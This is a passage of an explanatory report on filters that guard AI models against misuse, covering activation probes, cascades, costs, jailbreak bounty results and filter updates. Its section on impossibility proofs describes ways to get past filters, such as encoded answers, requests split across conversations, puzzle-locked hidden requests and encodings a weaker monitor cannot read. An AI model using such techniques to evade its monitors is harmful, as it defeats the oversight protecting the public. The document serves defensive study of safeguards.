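The weights come from the softmax function, which gives nearly all the weight to the highest scores. If a harmful exchange has smoothed scores of −4 and −4 in the opening and 3 where the dangerous part begins, the weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so training hardly penalises the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts nearly all of the penalty on the passage that looks most suspicious. This weighting suits a filter that cuts off an answer at the first flag, because a single high score is enough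 to cause a false positive.

When the filter runs on live traffic, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window:

new average = γ × new score + (1 − γ) × old average

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly older scores lose weight. The server only has to store one number for each answer, instead of the last 16 scores.

If the average passes the threshold, the exchange goes to the second-stage classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

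final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give −0.25. The classifier's score can therefore outweigh the probe's, although the probe's has slightly more than half the weight. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. The researchers tested this on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges and found that the probe's scores were less closely correlated with the Haiku-based classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together also stopped more attacks than a more expensive pair of separate classifiers.

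Training such a probe takes fairly little data. Cunningham and colleagues used only about a quarter of their training data, since more did not improve the results. They did need activations from every layer, because probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through. When harmful examples are scarce, a developer can still use its many harmless ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from as few as one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples generally gave better results than training on equal numbers of both. Adding a few positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse. They acknowledge that spam is a much easier concept than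 a disguised request for weapons.

### Compute and refusals in the four designs

Cunningham and colleagues compared how much compute four systems used and how often they refused. The last column of the table shows how many daily refusals each system's rate would produce on the service with 100 million exchanges a day.

| Design | Relative compute | Refusal rate in production | Refusals per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
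| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 73,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 38,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 36,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 50,000 |

The cheapest system also did best in red-teaming, but it refused about 39% more often than the two-stage cascade. The probe may be responsible, since it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. But the systems guarded different Claude models at different times, so some of the gap may come from differences in users and their requests.

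Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first Constitutional Classifiers and measured their refusals in the same way as the new system's. The table shows that refusals fell by about a third from that version, so most of the progress since the older design has been in compute. The researchers also compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% originally measured for the first classifiers, which would be a more than sevenfold improvement, but the comparison in the table is fairer.

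Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports additional compute of about 1%. This is consistent with the table, since the first Constitutional Classifiers increased compute by 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. Cunningham and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference, but the production figures come from Anthropic's own traffic, so outsiders cannot check them.

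Savings can also be larger in tests than in production. On the red-teaming data, a probe followed by a Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. By the cost formula, a hundredfold saving requires an escalation rate of about 1%. The rate measured on live traffic was 5.5%, which gives a saving of about 18-fold over the classifier alone.

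### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues also found that probes can do much of the filtering a language model would do, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Their cyberattack probes use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on the input only, so they cannot catch an answer that is more harmful than the request suggested. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

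The main difficulty was the length of prompts. The researchers trained the probes mostly on short prompts, because the activations for very long ones do not fit in the memory of the training chips. They then hid harmful requests in long prompts full of computer code. Comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers simply instructed to classify the prompt.

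| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Selected probe, highest window average | 3.03% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% |
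| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 19.67% |

The simple linear probe missed nearly every long attack because it gives each token equal weight. In a 900,000-token input, a harmful request of 500 tokens gets less than 0.06% of the weight. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but harmless code still outweighed the request in most cases.

Taking the highest running average instead of the overall average catches most of the attacks, since the harmless text around a short harmful passage no longer lowers the score as much. But a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of places where harmless text could produce a high score. One probe that used the highest score of any single token missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. As a compromise, the selected probe uses learned weights to average the scores within each window of 10 tokens, then takes the highest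 average.

Training directly on long prompts worked about as well as the better pooling method but cost 22 times as much, so a developer that wants to retrain frequently has good reason to choose pooling. The figures for security conversations are less certain than the others. They are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set contained only about 61 conversations.

DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds to allow requests that the probe scores very low, block those it scores very high and defer the uncertain ones to a language model. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, never blocks an exchange on its own. When DeepMind's system deferred about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its overall error was lower than with either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting, at roughly one-fiftieth of Flash's cost, also had a lower error than Flash alone.

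The exact ranking is uncertain because the error bars are wide and most overlap. The result also depends on DeepMind's choice to weight errors on ordinary traffic most heavily. Still, deferring more cases to the language model reduced the error only up to a point, after which it rose because the language model's answers were replacing the probe's on cases where the probe was more often right. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was also a worse second stage than Flash at every level of cost.

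### Tests on open models

Researchers outside the large companies can repeat some of this work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2. Some of these researchers work at Anthropic, so the study is not fully independent. The team found that probes like those Cunningham and colleagues use react too strongly to a few technical terms in harmless text, even after training on many harmless scientific examples.

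Their remedy is to average the eight highest-scoring windows during training, instead of letting the single highest dominate. The probe then has to score a harmful exchange high in several places and a harmless one low even in its eight most suspicious windows. They also penalise uneven scores in harmless exchanges. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless exchanges, the new probe caught about 36% more harmful ones than strong earlier probes. A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking, but it is modest for a first stage. On the service with 100 million exchanges a day, it would send about a million harmless ones to the second stage.

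The new probe on Llama 3.1 has 262,000 parameters. He and colleagues compared it with a classifier made by adding about 90 million trainable parameters to a language model. The two were about equal on biology, the probe was better on chemistry, and the classifier was better on a broader set of high-stakes conversations. The probe did worse on long professional discussions full of technical terms, so specialists would probably account for a large share of the escalations.

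In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) independently tested whether probes add almost nothing to the cost of running a working system. They built very small probes that check whether a few features of the activations are present and combine the results with a simple logical rule, such as "the first or the second, but not the third". With 1,000 of these probes running at once, Gemma 2 9B still processed text at 97–98% of its normal speed, which supports the claim about cost. But the probes' accuracy averaged only 80% across 24 tasks, so probes this small are too inaccurate to block anyone on their own.

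A probe needs maintenance that a separate classifier does not, because it reads the main model's activations, and a change to that model can shift the probe's scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes probes that no longer had their intended false-positive rate after such an update. Measuring the false-positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts, at the threshold in use, detected most of the damaging updates. Checking whether the probe still ranked harmful texts above harmless ones missed most of them. Measuring the false-positive rate takes few resources, and developers can do it before every release.

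Thresholds can also be wrong from the start. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that a threshold set for 10% false alarms on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, produced 18.67% on the test data. The paper calculates that chance would produce a gap that large less than 0.2% of the time, so the test data probably differed from the data used to set the threshold. In a cascade with a nearly free first stage, an error like this would almost double the total cost.

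### Checking an answer without slowing it down

A filter that costs little to run can still annoy users if they have to wait for it. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for the delay when a guard model checks an answer sentence by sentence. In its example, an answer has 160 tokens in 16 short chunks, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. If the main model waits for the verdict after every chunk, the checks add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. A single check at the end adds only 36 milliseconds, but the user has to either wait for the complete answer or see unchecked text.

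The third option is to check each chunk while the main model writes the next. The main model then has to wait only if a check takes longer than writing a chunk. At 50 tokens per second, a 10-token chunk takes 200 milliseconds to write, so each 36-millisecond check finishes in time and only the last one adds to the delay. The checks would slow the main model only if it wrote more than about 280 tokens per second. The chat service still has to hold back each chunk until its check is complete.

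Checking every token is harder because the guard has to keep up with the main model. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an open guard model that labels each token as safe, unsafe or controversial as the main model produces it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) gives an average of 9.8 milliseconds per token for Llama 3 8B and 99.2 milliseconds for the 70-billion-parameter version. A guard that takes 30 milliseconds per check would finish before the larger model's next token, but the smaller model would produce about three tokens during each check. Large models are therefore easier to guard in real time, and the filter adds proportionally less to their cost.

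### Filtering without access to activations

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can train a probe on the model's activations. Providers such as Anthropic or OpenAI send their customers only text, so a customer's own filter has to be a separate model, though it can be very small.

The cheapest good option is often an encoder, a language model that outputs a score or label instead of generating text. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares the encoder Ettin-150 with Llama Guard 4, a guard model with 12 billion parameters, on the same rented machine. The encoder took 3.6 milliseconds per conversation and Llama Guard took 718. At the machine's price of $22.03 an hour, checking a million conversations would cost about $25 with the encoder and $4,670 with Llama Guard. The machine had fairly old graphics chips, so both could run faster on newer hardware. The encoder can also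 run without graphics chips on a server that costs $0.25 an hour.

Other comparisons show a smaller gap. *Opir* (2026) reports that its family of encoders takes 9 to 16 milliseconds to process a text of 1,024 tokens, while a guard model with 8 billion parameters takes 98. It also claims comparable or better accuracy, but these figures come from Opir's developers and are not enough on their own to justify choosing it as a filter.

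A small company can build its own cascade from these parts. Suppose it handles a million conversations a day, runs the encoder on all of them and sends 5% to Llama Guard. By the cost formula, it would pay $25 + 0.05 × $4,670, or about $260 a day. Running Llama Guard on every conversation would cost 18 times as much.

A cascade helps only if the second stage is better than the first on the cases it receives. *HoloAegis* (2026) tested a first stage that needs little computation, which compares texts by their position in a mathematical space, with a language model as the second. On XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for excessive refusals, the cascade raised the score from 0.62 to 0.94 out of 1, but it had to send 96% of cases to the language model, so it saved almost nothing. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, escalation lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.84 because the first stage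 was better than the language model. A deployer should therefore test both stages separately on the uncertain cases from its own traffic before combining them.

Off-the-shelf filters also need their thresholds adjusted. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested several open guard models on cases about data protection, finance and other regulated areas. Resetting the threshold using ten labelled pairs of examples raised Qwen3Guard's F1 score from 0.16 to 0.80 and WildGuard's from 0.12 to 0.72. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. These models were trained to detect unsafe content, not breaches of regulations, so the test was outside their usual domain, as a small company's own rules often will be. Spending an afternoon labelling examples may improve such a filter more than buying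 a larger one.

Changing a guard's threshold will not make it apply a rule that has no effect on its verdicts. Sadhu and colleagues found that deleting or replacing a guard's rule did not change the guard's accuracy. One guard that accepts custom rules correctly identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, yet its verdict barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the behaviour. The guards had learned what violations usually look like. Keywords can also mislead them. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a model with no training on the task wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate legal questions (36%), apparently because they contained alarming terms.

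Of the methods that Sadhu and colleagues tested, only step-by-step reasoning by a language model applied the written rule reliably. Reasoning is slow and expensive, so a company with unusual rules would do best to use it as the second stage of a cascade. The first stage would not have to understand the rules, so it could be a simple topic filter that escalates everything they might cover.

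## How far a filter can resist circumvention, and how that is tested

A filter that is cheap to run has much less computing power than the model it checks. Computer scientists have proved that, for some models and some kinds of harm, there are attacks that no such filter can detect. The proofs don't show how hard those attacks are to find in a real system, so developers and governments pay people to look for them.

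### What the impossibility proofs establish

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a filter that reads only the model's answer. They reason that if an answer is forbidden, an encrypted copy that the user can decrypt should be forbidden too, because the user learns the same thing from both. They also assume that the model can encode its answers when a user tells it how.

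Even a harmless answer, such as a cake recipe, stands for a forbidden text in some code, and a filter that reads only the answer cannot detect whether the user has that code. To rule out every forbidden message, the filter would have to block the recipe and, for the same reason, every other answer. It must therefore either block every possible answer or allow them all.

This is a very strict standard. To use a code in which a cake recipe stands for a weapon recipe, the user would need to know in advance what the model would write. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would more likely use a general-purpose code. Many of these codes turn text into obvious gibberish, which a filter can block, though with some false positives. The theorem also does not cover filters that check the request and the answer together, such as exchange classifiers.

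For computer code, the paper draws on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, which shows that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. Glukhov and colleagues note that this strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A filter can also block any program it cannot classify, though programmers would not tolerate much blocking of this kind.

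The argument about "mosaic prompts" is harder to answer. A user can request the parts of something harmful in separate conversations, where each part has ordinary uses, and then put them together. A filter that judges one exchange at a time has no grounds to block any of them. But the user needs to know which parts to request and how they fit together, and a novice often doesn't.

Even a filter that permits only two different answers lets a user extract one bit of information per request. A 600-token answer has roughly 2,400 characters, or 19,200 bits, so extracting it would take about 19,200 requests. That is possible in principle, but it would stand out in an account's history.

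Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that are weaker than the model they guard. Their main theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts, must let ordinary ones through, and must run much faster than the model. Its developers can query the model freely while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues prove that for some models, no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

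The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but slow to solve. In the best-known kind, the solver has to compute

r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring r a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers do not help. The person who made the puzzle has a shortcut, because they made n by multiplying two secret prime numbers.

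If n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver who doesn't know the primes squares ten times and gets 16. Anyone who knows the primes can calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and use it to shrink the exponent. Dividing 2^10 = 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large t, the repeated squaring can take hours or years, while the shortcut still takes a fraction of a second.

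In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request with a puzzle and hides it in text that looks like an ordinary prompt. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, but the model can solve it and follow the request. Ball and colleagues designed the model to look for such puzzles, and they call its behaviour contrived. They argue that such weaknesses still deserve attention. In 2016, for example, attackers stole over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that hold digital money, through a flaw that had once seemed a theoretical edge case.

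Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that read both the request and the answer. It holds even if the filter has somewhat more computing power than the model, but it requires the harm to be extremely hard to recognise. In the proof, whether an answer is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle that no filter could solve in a reasonable time. The result could matter for a long business plan whose effects nobody can foresee, but it matters less for a weapon recipe in plain language, which an expert can recognise by reading it.

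Given these proofs, a developer cannot guarantee that a weak, text-only filter will catch everything a stronger model can understand. The proofs do not show that any particular filter fails, or how long an attacker would need to get past it.

A milder version of the problem occurs in practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) notes that an attacker and a capable model can communicate in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model cannot interpret. A developer that upgrades its main model without improving the filter may therefore make the service easier to attack.

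### Replies to the proofs

Probes are the most direct response to both papers, which assume a filter that cannot read the model's internals. If the model decodes a hidden request before following it, the decoded request should leave traces in the activations that the probe reads, so the probe does not have to decode anything. The main theorem of Ball and colleagues depends on a difference in speed, which would then matter much less.

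The theorem therefore does not apply to a probe, but a probe may still fail. A simple probe detects only patterns like those in its training data, and Glukhov and colleagues expect that it would be hard to prove such methods reliable. In Anthropic's cascade, the probe also shares the final decision with a classifier that reads only text, so if the classifier misses a disguise, its score can outweigh the probe's.

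Evading a filter can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with two attacks on Claude Opus 4 that split up the request and disguised the answer. On GPQA Diamond, the model scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Random guessing on this multiple-choice test gives 25%, so the attacks removed about 85% and 51% of the model's advantage over guessing.

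This reply affects only how much an undetected attack matters. The theorems concern whether a filter can detect an attack, and an attack that produces a poor answer can still go undetected. The loss of quality also varies, and it may be shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its best jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that the loss disappears as models become more capable, and advises developers not to rely on it.

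Developers can also look for misuse after the fact. A later check does not have to keep up with the model, so it could in principle solve a puzzle that the live filter had no time to solve. It can also compare several conversations from one account, as detecting a mosaic requires. It therefore avoids some of the proofs' assumptions, but by then the user has the answer. Later detection can prevent further requests and help the developer fix the weakness. This can limit the harm from circumvention, but it does not itself make the live filter more effective.

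Anthropic combines these approaches. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company wrote that it suspects no provider can currently resist every jailbreak, and that it expects someone to find a universal one eventually. It aims to ensure that jailbreaks are either narrow or take a lot of resources to produce, and to detect successful ones quickly. For this purpose it keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days. Whether the strategy works depends partly on the resources needed to produce a universal jailbreak, which red-teamers try to measure.

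### Counting successful attacks

Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties of up to $35,000 for jailbreaks. Participants had to find one approach that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a checklist based on what an unguarded model would provide. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk finding if more than five of its eight answers passed.

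The four filters received different amounts of testing, so the researchers compared findings per attempt. They left out participants whose requests the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, since these people may have been using the free access for something else. The 95% ranges in the table, which are not from the paper, show the underlying rates compatible with each count.

| Design | High-risk findings | Attempts | Findings per 100,000 attempts | 95% range | Attacks that passed all eight questions |
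|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 1.0–3.2 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.1–3.2 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.3–2.1 | 0 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.01–2.8 | 0 |

The ranges assume a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If λ is the expected number of findings, the probability of seeing one or none is

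e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

The probability of one or fewer findings falls to 2.5% when the expected number, λ, is 5.57. The single finding against the newest filter is therefore compatible with a rate as high as 5.57 in 198,000 attempts, or 2.8 per 100,000, which is higher than the rate measured for the oldest filter.

Comparing the filters directly gives a similar result. The oldest and newest filters had 14 findings between them, and the newest received 22% of the attempts. If both were equally easy to break, the newest would have had at most one of the 14 findings about 15% of the time. In the same comparison with the two-stage cascade, the newest filter would do this well by chance about 51% of the time. The results give weak evidence that the newest filter is more robust than the oldest, and almost none that it is more robust than the cascade.

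More testing would narrow the range around the newest filter's measured rate. If findings continued at that rate, the researchers would need about 2.5 million attempts to bring the top of the range below the cascade's measured rate of 0.88.

The true uncertainty is wider than these ranges, because attempts are not independent. One person may submit thousands of variations on the same idea, and one skilled participant can account for several findings. The rules also changed between rounds. For the two cascades, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading checklists, and paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones. The samples probably made attacks easier, and the lower payments may have discouraged people from submitting partial successes.

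The time participants needed is also hard to compare. Four attacks on the separate classifiers passed all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours by the participants' own estimates. The one such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The five high-risk findings against the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours, and the only finding against the newest filter took 30 hours.

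Cunningham and colleagues point out that no other filter withstood 30 hours of attack before its quickest high-risk finding. That comparison favours a filter with few findings, because the fastest of 13 attacks will usually be faster than a single attack.

The 30-hour figure also excludes the time spent by participants who failed. In total, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest filter and produced one finding. With only one finding, the 95% range for hours per finding runs from about 300 to 69,000. An attacker working alone should expect to need closer to the collective total than to the winner's 30 hours, unless they are unusually skilled.

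Attackers' skill seems to make a large difference. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade in 569,000 attempts. However, Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A low count from a bounty programme is therefore poor evidence that a filter, even the newest one, can resist a determined expert.

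### Outside tests of how much effort an attack takes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models with its own attackers. It reports that it has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but that some have become much harder to break. It compared two models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model with a publicly known method. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new method, roughly a 40-fold increase in effort.

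These are single results from one expert team, so the exact ratio means little. The change from a known method to a new one is more informative, because people without expertise can copy a published jailbreak but would struggle to invent one. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts did.

The improvement has been uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, says that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies also says that some of the latest models from different companies take about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. The institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its robustness, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation. It attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their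 safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, also found a range of vulnerabilities in successive versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, both before and after deployment. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) has since announced an automated technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, hours of expert labour will become a less useful measure of how hard an attack is.

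Timm and colleagues, who work with the research organisation FAR.AI, measured cost in money instead. In July 2026 they tested four leading models with combinations of 67 known techniques. They chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemistry or cyberattacks.

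| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would actually pay. The difference between the models is far too large to be due to chance. It also limits what a good filter can achieve alone, because an attacker blocked by one model can switch to a less protected one.

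Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still have universal jailbreaks, even though the tests found none in either model. When a random sample of 1,000 contains no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, so if the sample is representative, up to 300,000 combinations could work. The researchers also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are often the most powerful.

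The automated grader adds to the uncertainty. Compared with human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If its misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The grader rarely counted a failed jailbreak as successful, so the reported numbers are more likely too low than too high.

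Each of these tests uses a different definition of a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues looked for attacks that worked on all eight of their questions, while Timm and colleagues required an attack to work on 75% of 72 requests in one area. The same model with the same filter can therefore pass one test and fail the other.

The UK institute does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, partly because building a model with any given capability gets cheaper over time. It argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can still delay dangerous uses, giving society time to prepare, which it calls an "adaptation buffer". On this view, a filter that experts can break after many hours is still useful if the delay is long enough.

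### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A count of jailbreaks does not distinguish minor ones from disastrous ones. This became a practical problem in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow and minor. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

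Anthropic's published early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Other tools can do the same, or an expert has to pick out the few correct outputs |
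| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | Using it requires great skill with language models |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

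If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Another is that the developer has no quick way to fix it.

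The draft uses Log4Shell, the logging flaw discussed earlier, to show that a jailbreak's rating depends on when it occurs. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would receive a severe rating. Today the same output would provide no capability gain, so the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

This makes the scale more useful for deciding how urgently to respond than for comparing filters over time. A jailbreak's rating can fall because a competitor has released a stronger model, or rise because someone has posted the technique online, while the filter stays the same.

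Capability gain is the hardest axis to assess because assessors have to find out what all other available tools can do. Anthropic has an interest in low ratings for jailbreaks of its own models, so the scores would be more credible if outsiders assigned them.

### Estimating misses in live traffic

Red-teaming does not measure how many harmful answers reach users on an ordinary day. Reviewers can read a random sample of exchanges that the filter let through, but the sample will probably contain no harmful ones.

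Suppose reviewers read 30,000 such exchanges and find nothing harmful. If p is the share of harmful exchanges, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^30,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident only that the share is below 1 in 10,000. On the example service with 100 million exchanges a day, there could still be up to 10,000 missed harmful exchanges a day.

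The earlier example assumed only 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, of which the filter missed 100. Reviewers who found nothing harmful in a sample of 30,000 exchanges therefore could not distinguish this filter from one that missed all 1,000. To show that the filter misses fewer than 100 a day, they would have to read about 3 million exchanges without finding a harmful one. At three minutes each, that would take 150,000 hours.

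Reviewers may also overlook the disguises that got past the filter, which widens the range further. If they recognise only 80% of harmful exchanges, the clean sample of 30,000 is consistent with the filter missing up to 12,500 a day.

A cascade can narrow part of the search. At the rates measured for Anthropic's newest filter, the probe would escalate 5.5 million of the day's exchanges, and the second stage would clear all but 50,000 of them. If reviewers read 30,000 of the roughly 5.45 million cleared exchanges and find nothing harmful, the second stage misses at most about 545 a day. The other 94.5 million exchanges, which the probe never escalated, would need their own sample. If reviewers read 30,000 of those and found nothing harmful, there could still be up to about 9,450 misses.

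Developers can also plant test attacks in live traffic. If a filter blocks all 300 planted attacks of one kind, it probably misses less than 1% of attacks of that kind. This takes far less work than reviewing randomly chosen exchanges because every planted exchange is harmful, but the result does not apply to kinds of attack the developer has not thought of.

Another method compares the filter with a slower check that runs later. Suppose the later check, followed by human review, finds 500 harmful exchanges in one day's stored traffic, and the live filter had blocked 450 of them. That suggests the filter catches 90% of harmful exchanges. Running a large guard model on all 100 million exchanges would cost about $467,000 at the price given earlier for Llama Guard, so a developer might do this only occasionally.

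This estimate assumes that the two checks miss different things. If the day also contained 200 well-disguised attacks that neither check could detect, the estimate would still be 90%, but the live filter would have caught only 900 of 1,200 harmful exchanges, or 75%. A probe and a text classifier are a better pair than two text classifiers because their mistakes overlap less.

Stored conversations are most useful once someone has reported a new jailbreak, because the developer can then search for earlier uses of it. Anthropic gives research into jailbreaks as one reason for keeping Fable 5 data. Such a search can find attacks that the filter scored as completely harmless, which reviewers would almost never find in a random sample. With data kept for 30 days, the search cannot show whether anyone used the jailbreak before that.

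## Updating the filter as attacks and complaints come in

People keep inventing new jailbreaks, so a filter that stays the same misses more of them over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and harmless prompts and tested it on the next nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The data are from 2023, and the researchers assumed that attackers were not trying to evade this detector. A filter that attackers can test directly would probably become outdated faster.

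Successful attacks reveal harmful outputs that the filter missed, and complaints from legitimate users reveal requests that it should have allowed. A developer has to correct each kind of error without making the other worse.

### The update loop

An update goes through seven steps, and a different fault can enter at each one.

| Step | What the developer does | Fault that can enter |
|---|---|---|
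| Collect | Gathers reports, complaints and flagged traffic | Attackers poison the feedback with false complaints |
| Revise the rules | Changes the classifier constitution | One incident changes a rule that affects many other requests |
| Generate data | Has language models write examples under the new rules | The examples resemble the reported attack too closely (overfitting) |
| Retrain | Trains the classifier on the new examples | The classifier forgets older attacks |
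| Recalibrate | Sets a threshold for the new scores | The filter drifts towards blocking more |
| Shadow deployment | Records the new filter's verdicts on live traffic | The traffic contains no attacks aimed at the new filter |
| Release | Lets the new filter act | The release comes too late, or the developer cannot reverse it |

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely automated loop for updating the filter that Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company, sells to other businesses. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and preparing examples. Language models then write training data in about five hours and check it in three, and retraining takes six. The whole update takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs a second stage of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months the loop dealt with 14 of 15 new threats.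 It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and the staff took over. All these figures come from Sangfor and its research partners.

Sangfor learns of new jailbreaks from customers, its own red-teaming, research papers and online forums. It also searches its traffic for kinds of harm that nobody has named yet. The system represents the meaning of each conversation as a list of numbers, x, and compares it with the ten most similar training examples:

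novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity between x and each of the ten)

The score is close to 0 if the conversation resembles something the filter has trained on. The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples, groups them by similarity and shows staff only groups of at least 30. On the service with 100 million exchanges a day, about a million would pass the first test even if the traffic looked just like the training data, so much of the reduction in what staff review comes from the grouping. Staff may never see a rare attack because too few similar conversations exist to form a group, which is tolerable if the filter is meant to block gambling tips but serious if it is meant to block help with biological weapons.

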